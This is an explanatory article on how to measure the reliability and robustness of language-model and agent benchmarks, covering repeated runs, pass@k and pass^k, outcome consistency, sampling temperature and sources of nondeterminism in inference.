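# Robustness and reliability in language model benchmarks with fixed scenarios

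## Two questions about one scenario

A language model benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Evaluators often give the model each task once, in one wording, and report the share of tasks it completed successfully. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this score leaves much unknown about an AI agent, a language model that calls tools such as databases or payment systems and acts on what they return. The score does not show whether the agent would succeed if it tried the same task again or if the user phrased the instruction differently.

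Reliability and robustness need separate experiments. To measure reliability, an evaluator can send an identical prompt many times and record how often the outcome recurs. To measure robustness, the evaluator can keep the underlying situation fixed, change one circumstance and record whether the typical outcome changes. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other, even though both experiments collect many responses to essentially the same problem.

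### The parts of a comparison

A passenger asks an airline's customer-service agent, "Can I get a refund for order #12345?" Rabanser and colleagues use this request to illustrate how an agent's answers can vary across repeated attempts. In their example, an agent given the same query and policy each time might approve the refund in three attempts out of five and deny it in the other two. Suppose also that the policy allows the refund, so approval is correct.

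The *scenario* is the situation the agent faces, which here consists of the passenger, the order and the policy. It stays the same throughout a comparison. A *condition* is one version of the scenario in which a stated feature has a particular value. The passenger's original sentence is one condition. "I want my money back for order 12345" is another, and so is the original sentence with an order database that times out on the first query. A *run* is one complete response or, for an agent, one complete episode from the passenger's message to the final decision. Other writers call it a trial, a sample, an epoch or a replicate. A *cell* is one scenario under one condition, together with all its runs, so the five attempts above form one cell.

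The *success rate* of a cell, written p, is the probability that a run in it shows the outcome the evaluator is scoring. Evaluators can only estimate p from a limited number of runs. Three approvals in five runs give an estimate of 0.6, but an agent with a true rate of 0.9 would still approve three times or fewer in about 8% of five-run batches. A "success" doesn't have to be a right answer. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), models choose between a sure payoff and a gamble, and the scored outcome is which one the model takes.

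Holding a condition fixed is harder for an agent than for a chatbot. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), which also uses a refund agent as its example, describes how an apparently repeated request can differ between runs: the system may retrieve different material, its memory or a database row may have changed, or a tool may time out. Fixing the random seed, the number that initialises a program's random draws, does not stop a database row from changing. An evaluator who overlooks such changes will mistake several conditions for one. Using recorded tool outputs or a frozen copy of the environment keeps the runs in the same condition. Letting the environment vary is also legitimate, as long as the evaluator attributes the resulting spread to the whole deployed system and not to the model alone.

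### Sampling temperature

Much of the disagreement between runs in one cell comes from the way a language model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. (With a subscript, p is the probability of a token; without one, it is still the success rate of a cell.) T is the *sampling temperature*. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) gives a typical range of 0 to 2.

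Suppose the refund agent has only two possible next tokens, "approve" with a score of 2 and "deny" with a score of 1.

| T | Probability of "approve" | Probability of "deny" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

With two tokens, only the gap between their scores matters. Dividing by T widens that gap as T falls, from 1 at T = 1 to 2 at T = 0.5 and 10 at T = 0.1, where the agent writes "deny" about once in 22,000 draws. At exactly T = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

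Lowering the temperature makes runs agree more often, whether or not the answer they agree on is right. If the policy forbade the refund, "deny" would be the correct token, and the success rate would fall from 0.27 to 0.12 to almost zero across the same three settings. The agent would become more repeatable but less successful, with no change to the model's underlying scores.

Real agents reach a decision over many tokens, so a single softmax doesn't give the success rate of a cell. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy agent whose next token determines whether it looks up the order, escalates the case, asks for clarification or denies the request. With their invented scores, it looks up the order with probability 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.869 at T = 0.5. At T = 1, more than a third of runs therefore take some other action. Each action brings back different information and leads to different text,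 so one draw can change the final decision. Greedy decoding removes the draws, but runs can still differ. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and still found low agreement.

### Two properties of the success rate

Write s for the scenario, c for the condition and p(s, c) for the success rate of the cell that they define. Score each run 1 for success and 0 for failure, and treat the runs as independent draws. They then scatter around p(s, c) with variance

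p(s, c) × (1 − p(s, c)),

which is zero when p(s, c) is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p(s, c) is 0.5. Reliability concerns this scatter, with c fixed. The same fact has a more concrete form: two runs in the cell agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a refund agent with a true rate of 0.6 that comes to 0.52, barely better than two coin tosses.

Robustness concerns how p(s, c) itself moves as c ranges over a set C of conditions that should make no difference. One simple measure is the gap between the best and the worst of them:

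max p(s, c) − min p(s, c), for c in C.

A gap of zero means that the agent is perfectly robust over C. The gap is defined using true rates, so chance variation between runs doesn't affect it, though it does affect an evaluator's estimates of those rates.

Four imaginary refund agents, each facing the original request and a reworded one, show how the properties come apart.

| Agent | p, original wording | p, reworded | Average | Reliable? | Robust? |
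|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No | No |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Yes | Yes |

Agents A, B and C would all have an expected score of 50% on a benchmark that pooled the two wordings, but their users would have quite different experiences. If agent A denies a passenger's request, she can send the same message again with a 50% chance of approval. Agent B denies the wrong phrasing every time, so a passenger who uses it has to reword her request.

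Agent D denies every valid refund in every wording, so it is perfectly reliable and perfectly robust, but useless. Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability as (2p − 1)², which gives agent D the top score of 1, the same as an agent that never errs. Their measure of robustness divides by baseline accuracy, which is zero for agent D, so it is undefined. A reliability or robustness figure therefore means little without the success rate.

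The table lists true success rates, which an evaluator does not know. With a single run per wording, agent A's two outcomes will differ half the time by chance, and the evaluator will record a robustness failure even though the agent's success rate is the same for both wordings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports within-model variance of 10–34% and warns that evaluations with one sample per prompt risk mistaking sampling noise for an effect of the prompt.

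Robustness and reliability also depend on what the evaluator scores. An agent may approve the refund in every run but check the policy first in some runs and the order first in others. It is then reliable if the evaluator scores only its decisions, but not if the evaluator also scores its procedure. An auditor may care a great deal about this inconsistency, even if the passenger doesn't care at all.

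Measuring robustness also requires deciding which conditions belong in C. Rewording the request belongs there because it is a *meaning-preserving variation*, one that leaves the correct response the same. Moving the purchase date outside the refund window changes the correct response, so it should be excluded from C. An agent whose approval rate did not change after that move would be at fault.

Researchers disagree about the cases between these easy ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, since otherwise they may not measure the same thing. Mikaelson and colleagues deliberately vary the answer format and whether the model explains its thinking before it answers, reasoning that a genuine preference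 about risk should survive both changes. If a model's choices shift when the prompt demands structured data instead of free text, the model has failed a test of stability under Mikaelson and colleagues' rule, but under Messing's rule the evaluator may have changed the test. Which rule fits depends on the claim being made. A claim that a model has a settled disposition has to hold across formats, but a claim about how well an agent handles refunds in the one format its operator uses does not.

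### Competing vocabularies

Researchers do not agree on what to call these properties. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) uses "reliability" for what it measures by sending each prompt about 100 times under the same conditions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses the word for stability across paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model's robustness is its tolerance of rewording, and a benchmark's reliability is whether its ranking of models stays the same when the questions are reworded.

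Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call both properties reliability but distinguish two kinds. *Test-retest reliability* is agreement between results when the same test is repeated. *Parallel-forms reliability* is agreement between results from different versions of a test that should measure the same thing. Mikaelson and colleagues apply both ideas to language models, calling them "sampling stability" and "perturbation stability". They reserve "consistency" for stability under larger changes, such as whether the payoff goes to the model or to a human. Rabanser and colleagues instead use "consistency" for similar behaviour in repeated runs under identical conditions, so a claim that a model is "consistent" can refer to either repeated runs or changed conditions. Their term "reliability" covers consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence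 matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures cause).

Agent D would not be reliable by engineers' definition, which also requires a system to perform without failure. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, adopts the definitions of an international standard. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. An agent that repeats the same mistake forever is unreliable in this sense. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the classical engineering definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, because the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will meet or what its operating conditions are. They call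 their own scheme a "working operationalization", a set of measures that evaluators can compute now.

Some papers use statistical terms instead of "robustness" and "reliability". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, the variation that arises when a model generates different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, the variation that arises because a benchmark contains one sample of questions and not another. Prediction noise corresponds only roughly to unreliability, because Wang allows choices such as prompt formatting to contribute to it, and these are changes of condition. Data noise has less to do with robustness than it may appear to, because it comes from the choice of scenarios. The airline's benchmark would have data noise even if every passenger wrote in the same way, since a different sample of passengers would have brought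 easier or harder cases. Messing has separate terms for three sources of variation: items (here, scenarios), prompt variants and "replicate noise" within a cell. These terms match the definitions above most closely.

From here on, *reliability* means how far repeated runs of an unchanged prompt agree, and *robustness* means how little the success rate, or the typical behaviour, changes across conditions that should not change it. These definitions follow NIST's distinction between given conditions and a variety of circumstances. They drop the engineers' requirement that the system also succeed, because the success rate already measures that. The narrow sense of reliability is also more useful than the umbrella sense for planning an experiment, because reducing uncertainty about repeated runs takes different tests from reducing uncertainty about changed conditions. With another hundred runs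 of the passenger's original sentence, the evaluator could estimate p(s, c) for that sentence more precisely, but would learn nothing about how the model responds to a passenger who asks for her money back in other words.

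## Repeating the same prompt to measure reliability

Suppose an evaluator sends the refund agent the passenger's original sentence ten times. The evaluator has to decide what to keep fixed between runs, how to score them and how to summarise the scores.

### Collecting the runs

The evaluator first fixes the full prompt, the tools and the data behind them, the model version, and settings such as temperature and maximum response length. Only the random draws should change between runs, so each run needs its own seed. Reusing one seed could reproduce the same draws and make the agent look more consistent than users will find it. Rabanser and colleagues used different seeds for the five runs of each task.

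Evaluators cannot easily hold a model fixed when it runs on a provider's servers. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, note that most providers' interfaces either offer no control over the seed or do not preserve determinism when the infrastructure changes. Evaluators can at least request a dated model version, if the provider offers one, and record when each run happened.

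A run covers everything that goes into one answer to the user. In self-consistency, the system samples several chains of reasoning and returns the majority answer. Those samples all belong to one run, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole vote to measure the method's reliability. Voting doesn't guarantee stable scores. Among ten reasoning methods that Potatmitis and colleagues tested with the same model, self-consistency had the noisiest scores across repeated runs.

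The runs must also be independent, meaning that for a given p, knowing the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Ordinary features of test software can make runs dependent. A cache may store the agent's first response and return it for the other nine requests, so that ten runs provide only as much information as one. If the evaluator doesn't reset the environment, the agent may refund the order in the first run and find it already refunded in the second. An agent with a memory may read its own notes from an earlier attempt, and runs sent in one burst may all be affected by the same database outage.

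Next, the evaluator scores each run 1 or 0. Benchmarks with graded scores need a pass mark for this. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, uses 0.75. Changing the pass mark to 0.70 or 0.80 gives nearly the same order in its ranking of models by how many tasks they pass in all three runs, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89. At 0.90, the correlation falls to 0.74.

If a language model scores the runs, its judgments may also vary. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same head-to-head comparisons three times, and all three verdicts agreed in 76.3% of cases. An evaluator who has such a judge score each run only once will attribute some of the judge's inconsistency to the agent. Potatmitis and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions on which another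 model graded the answers. Scoring one saved transcript several times shows how much of the spread comes from the judge.

If c of n runs succeed, c/n is an unbiased estimate of the true success rate p for any n. This means that its average over many batches of runs equals p. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that an average over many variants of a coding task is also unbiased, even with one run per variant. But one run of a cell can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, and it cannot reveal disagreement between runs.

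### At least one success, or all successes

Two measures are common when an agent attempts the same task k times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that every attempt succeeds. In a cell with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k.

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for tasks such as customer service, where an agent must succeed consistently. An airline, for example, can't have its agent decide the same refund request five times and then use the correct decision.

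With c successes in n runs, the standard estimates for one cell are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas imagine picking k of the n recorded runs at random. C(n, k) counts all the possible picks, C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes and C(n − c, k) counts those that contain only failures.

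Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the evaluator chooses k = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. The estimated pass@3 is 1, because the agent failed only twice and every pick therefore includes at least one success. The agent could still fail three times in a row. If its true success rate were 0.8, it would do so in 0.8% of three-run batches.

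Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would be simpler than counting picks, but it gives 0.51 instead of 0.47, and it overestimates pass^3 on average. For an agent with a true rate of 0.8, the true pass^3 is 0.512. Across repeated sets of ten runs, the cube of the observed rate averages 0.549, while the counting formula averages 0.512.

Pass^k falls quickly as k grows, even for an agent that usually succeeds. With p = 0.9, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

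This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models agents' runs as sequences of random steps, lists independence among the assumptions behind both measures. Suppose the refund agent always succeeds when the order database is working and always fails when it is down, which happens on one day in ten. Over many days its success rate is 0.9. But eight runs on the same day either all succeed or all fail, so the probability of eight successes is 0.9, not 0.43. An evaluator who collected every run on one day would probably see perfect agreement. Spreading the runs over several days and comparing agreement within a day with agreement between days would reveal the shared cause.

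A benchmark usually averages pass@k and pass^k over its scenarios. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Their 60,000 runs covered three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

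If every problem had the same success rate of 34.4%, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. The chance of solving five different problems drawn at random is still about 0.5%, which is lower than the actual pass^5. An airline therefore can't use pass^k to estimate how often its agent will get through a shift without a mistake, because its passengers don't all make the same request.

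Some papers set k equal to n, so that pass@k becomes the share of tasks with at least one success and pass^k the share with no failures. *Claw-Eval* treats a large gap between these shares as a sign that a model can complete a task but not consistently. This simplification works only for an average over many tasks. For one agent on one task, pass^k is either 0 or 1, and an agent with a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt will score 0 more often than 1 over eight attempts.

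*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success. It measures capability by the average success rate and reliability by the share of tasks with no failure. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate and calls the result "robustness". This is the probability that two more attempts at a task succeed, given that a first attempt did. Because the ratio comes from repeated runs of the same task, it measures something closer to reliability as defined here.

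### Outcome consistency and its bias

Pass^k depends on success as well as agreement, so agent D, which denies every valid refund, scores 0. Agent D scores 1 on (2p − 1)², which Rabanser and colleagues call *outcome consistency*. This measure equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance of a run's score to its largest possible value.

| True success rate p | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
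|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.729 | 0.430 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.64 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to put the observed rate c/n in its place. With few runs, this makes the agent look more consistent than it is. The square of the observed rate exceeds p² on average by p(1 − p)/n, since chance variation in c/n adds to its square. Expanding (2c/n − 1)² and taking the average gives an expected score of

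(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n.

The second term is the bias, and it is largest for an agent that succeeds at random half the time. Over five runs, such an agent gets all successes or all failures with probability 2/32 and scores 1. It gets a four-to-one split with probability 10/32 and scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split with probability 20/32 and scores 0.04. The average score is 0.2, although the true value is 0, which an odd number of runs can't produce.

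The bias preserves the order of two agents on average if both have the same number of runs per task. It becomes misleading when evaluators compare results based on different numbers of runs, since the same coin-tossing agent averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with twenty. Rabanser and colleagues, who used five runs, state that their measure is based on the "biased sample variance". They also corrected an error in the calculation in an earlier preprint, so anyone reusing the measure needs the formula from the later version.

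An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the score by n, subtracting 1 and dividing by n − 1. The corrected score equals twice the share of pairs of runs that agree, minus 1. For the refund agent that approved three requests out of five, 4 of the 10 pairs agree, so the score changes from 0.04 to −0.2. Negative scores should go unchanged into an average over many cells, because clipping them to zero would bring back part of the bias.

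### Stable totals from unstable scenarios

An agent's total score on a benchmark can stay almost the same from run to run even when its results on individual scenarios keep changing. An agent that passed or failed each of 500 scenarios by coin toss would average 50%, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points between runs, because lucky and unlucky tosses largely cancel. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested were not much steadier, with a median standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs. They calculate that, at the median level of variation, an evaluator would need about 9 full runs of each agent to detect a true improvement of 2 points with 80% probability, and 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point.

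*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of this cancellation. The benchmark tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude, which makes 32 cells. Its quality index, from 0 to 100, averages six components with equal weight. Five are scores from a language model that reviews the whole session, and the sixth, "formal verification", is the share of cells that pass objective checks such as software tests. Podivilov and colleagues ran the same configuration of one model, GLM-5.1, five times. The index had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94.

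| Formal checks passed, out of five runs | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Of the 32 cells, 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The average success rate was 72.5%, but 97% of cells passed at least once and only 47% passed every time. Outcome consistency was 0.59, or 0.49 after the correction for bias.

Results can change a lot between runs while the index changes little, because formal verification makes up only a sixth of the index. If the cells vary independently, the counts in the table imply that the number of passes in a run has a standard deviation of about 2, or 6 percentage points of the formal score. This variation moves the index by about one point, which is close to the fluctuation observed. Podivilov and colleagues found that formal verification accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index.

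They take the low variance of the index as evidence that their compact benchmark is stable, which is reasonable for comparing overall quality. They also describe the variance as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", which seems inconsistent with half of the benchmark being unstable. Some of the 15 cells with perfect records may be unstable too, since a cell with a true success rate of 0.9 has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. A developer who wants to know whether the assistant will complete a particular job should look at the individual cells rather than the index.

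Even differences in total score can be unstable when systems perform similarly. Potatmitis and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. They compared ten reasoning strategies with the model held fixed, such as answering directly or searching through a tree of partial solutions, and separately compared 12 models given the same direct prompts. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. An evaluator who ran the two leading strategies once each would fail to rank the better one first about a quarter of the time.

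Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance in scores on individual questions among its possible sources. Repetition accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, but these figures cover only shifts that affect a whole run of a benchmark, such as a run in which the system does slightly worse on every question. When a system answers one question correctly only in the first run and another only in the second, the two changes cancel in the total and end up mostly in the unexplained remainder. That remainder was 24.8% of the variance for strategies and 26.7% for models. It is a better indicator of the reliability of individual answers than the repetition figure, although it may also include inconsistency in the judge.

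The same study shows that raising the average score and making runs agree can require different changes. Clearer prompts and better software for extracting answers raised average scores but barely changed the width of the confidence intervals. Lowering the temperature to zero did not remove the variation either. In the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, the strategies that search through partial solutions must judge which ones are promising. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced this fallible judgement with an exact check, average scores rose and the spread between runs narrowed. The unreliability had come partly from this judging step, which a change to the final prompt could not affect.

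### What repetition leaves untested

Repeated runs measure reliability only under the conditions the evaluator held fixed, so repeating one wording doesn't show how the model handles another. Some designs repeat a scenario but let the wording vary. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer from fixed instructions, and its messages differ between runs. Yao and colleagues consider this an advantage because pass^k then reflects how well the agent handles differently worded conversations about the same request. But a low score could mean either that the agent responds differently to identical messages or that it responds consistently to each message but handles some wordings badly. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to save several of the customer's messages and run the agent repeatedly on each one.

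## What temperature zero removes and what it leaves

Running every condition ten times takes a lot of compute, so many evaluators set the temperature to zero and run each condition once. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), for example, compares models' answers to the same problems in standardised English and in African American Vernacular English, and reports its main results at temperature zero. Decoding at this setting is greedy, so the evaluator sees only one of the many responses the model could have written.

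That response need not end in the most common outcome. Suppose that at T = 1 the refund agent starts by checking the policy in 40% of runs, the order in 30% and the passenger's history in 30%. Suppose also that it denies the refund if it starts with the policy and approves it otherwise. The agent then approves the refund in 60% of sampled runs. At temperature zero it always starts with the policy, so it always denies the refund.

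The greedy response can also be very rare among sampled ones. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most probable word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Sampling would choose the most probable word ten times in a row with probability 0.45^10, or about once in 2,900 runs.

A single greedy run doesn't show how close the alternatives were to being chosen. If the agent's whole decision is one token, either "approve" or "deny", temperature zero turns any success rate above 0.5 into 1 and any below 0.5 into 0. This can make an agent look much more or much less robust than it is.

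| p at T = 1, original wording | p at T = 1, reworded | Gap at T = 1 | Gap at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |

The dialect study also tested some of its models at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with three answers per problem. GPT-4o did worse in one dialect at every temperature, but the gap generally narrowed as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature had less effect on the other models.

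### What rounding does to a benchmark score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how temperature zero can increase the variance between questions. In its example, a model answers a true/false test with a single token, and at T = 1 the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if its success rate at T = 1 was above 1/2, and always incorrectly if it was below, so half the questions score 1 and half score 0. The mean stays at 1/2, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

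In Miller's second example, the success rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so their mean is 2/3 and their variance is 1/27. Three quarters of that range lies above 0.5, so at temperature zero the model answers three quarters of the questions correctly. The mean rises to 3/4, and the variance between questions rises about fivefold, to 3/16.

The variance of a single run's score on a randomly chosen question is the variance between questions plus the average variance between runs of the same question.

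| Success rates at T = 1 | Temperature | Mean | Variance between questions | Variance between runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

In the first example, temperature zero doesn't help an evaluator who runs each question once, because it only moves variance from runs to questions. At T = 1, she could average K runs per question, which would give a total variance of 1/12 + 1/(6K), or 1/8 with four runs. At temperature zero, extra runs return the same answers, so the total stays at 1/4. If the test had 500 questions drawn from a larger pool, the standard error of the score would be 2.2 percentage points at temperature zero and 1.6 points with four runs at T = 1.

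In the second example, temperature zero makes a single run's score slightly less variable, but the score then estimates 3/4, whereas the model's success rate at T = 1 is 2/3. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. If the answer is a single token, the evaluator can read its probability from the model, which gives p without sampling. Otherwise, she can run each question enough times that the remaining variance between runs is small compared with the variance between questions.

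### Long responses

Miller's calculation assumes a single-token answer. In a longer response, each token depends on the ones before it, and a success rate above 0.5 no longer guarantees success at temperature zero. The agent that starts with the policy succeeds in 60% of sampled runs but fails at temperature zero. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports the reverse case, in which Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved a grade-school maths problem with greedy decoding but got 89% of its 128 sampled responses wrong. Messing warns that in a long chain of reasoning, greedy decoding can lock in early choices that do not reflect the model's broader distribution of answers.

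The effect on a benchmark score is therefore hard to predict. On the full set of maths problems, Qwen2-7B-Instruct also did significantly better with greedy decoding than with sampling. But Bjarnason and colleagues found the opposite when they tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview with two scaffolds. It solved 31.4% of problems at T = 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero with the first scaffold, and 34.4% and 19.2% with the second. Devstral-2 barely changed, scoring 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero with the first scaffold, but the change in temperature was much smaller.

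*EVALOOOP* (2025), a robustness benchmark for programming, uses greedy decoding partly because 13 models averaged almost the same score with it (6.38) as with sampling (6.37). But the average could hide changes in opposite directions, so temperature may still affect individual models' scores.

### Why runs still differ

Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can respond differently to the same prompt. The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) has an extreme example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A model computes each token's score from very long sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

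Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to how a graphics processor (GPU) schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time. It attributes the changes to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The server would give the same output for exactly the same batch, but a user controls only her own request, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues' results are compatible with this account, because their experiments varied the batch size,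 GPU type and number of GPUs.

To test the explanation, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving software SGLang that builds on this work.

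Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top scores are nearly tied, but a long response has many steps where that can happen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's preferred next token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and at each of those steps the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 85% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one change.

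A quick check can miss nondeterminism caused by batching. In one test, batching made no difference for texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps for batches of 8 and 16. An evaluator who tried only 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

The number format also matters. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in deployment, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its responses typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the variation disappeared on this test and was very small on other tests.

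*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, but switching formats changed the text produced for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. For one model, the answers to 19% of maths problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Strictly, this is a failure of robustness, because changing the number format changes the conditions. But a provider may serve the same model in different formats on different machines, and to an evaluator who doesn't know this, the differences will look like unreliability.

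These small numerical differences can change benchmark scores. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), Atıl, Aykent and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, using settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs of the same model on the same task. The 2024 preprint, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, includes results for each model and task. GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of logical deduction questions, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. It answered 88% of the mathematics questions correctly at least once and 44% correctly every time. Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of them correctly at least once and 3% correctly every time.

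Longer responses tended to be less stable, as expected from the calculation for near-ties. Atıl and colleagues could not inspect the providers' servers, so they could only speculate about the cause. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its responses were deterministic, which suggests the serving software was responsible. Their five models are now old, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini still gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero.

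Agents' scores vary at temperature zero too. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, and the standard deviation of the total score was never lower at temperature zero than at the recommended temperature. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Repeating a prompt at temperature zero gives some information about reliability, but ten identical responses collected when server load is low don't show that the model will give the same response when load is high.

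### When the setting has no effect

Many reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, do not let the user choose a temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, describes models that reject a temperature of zero when reasoning is on. It omits the setting from its requests to these models and marks their results with an asterisk, but still lists them under temperature zero.

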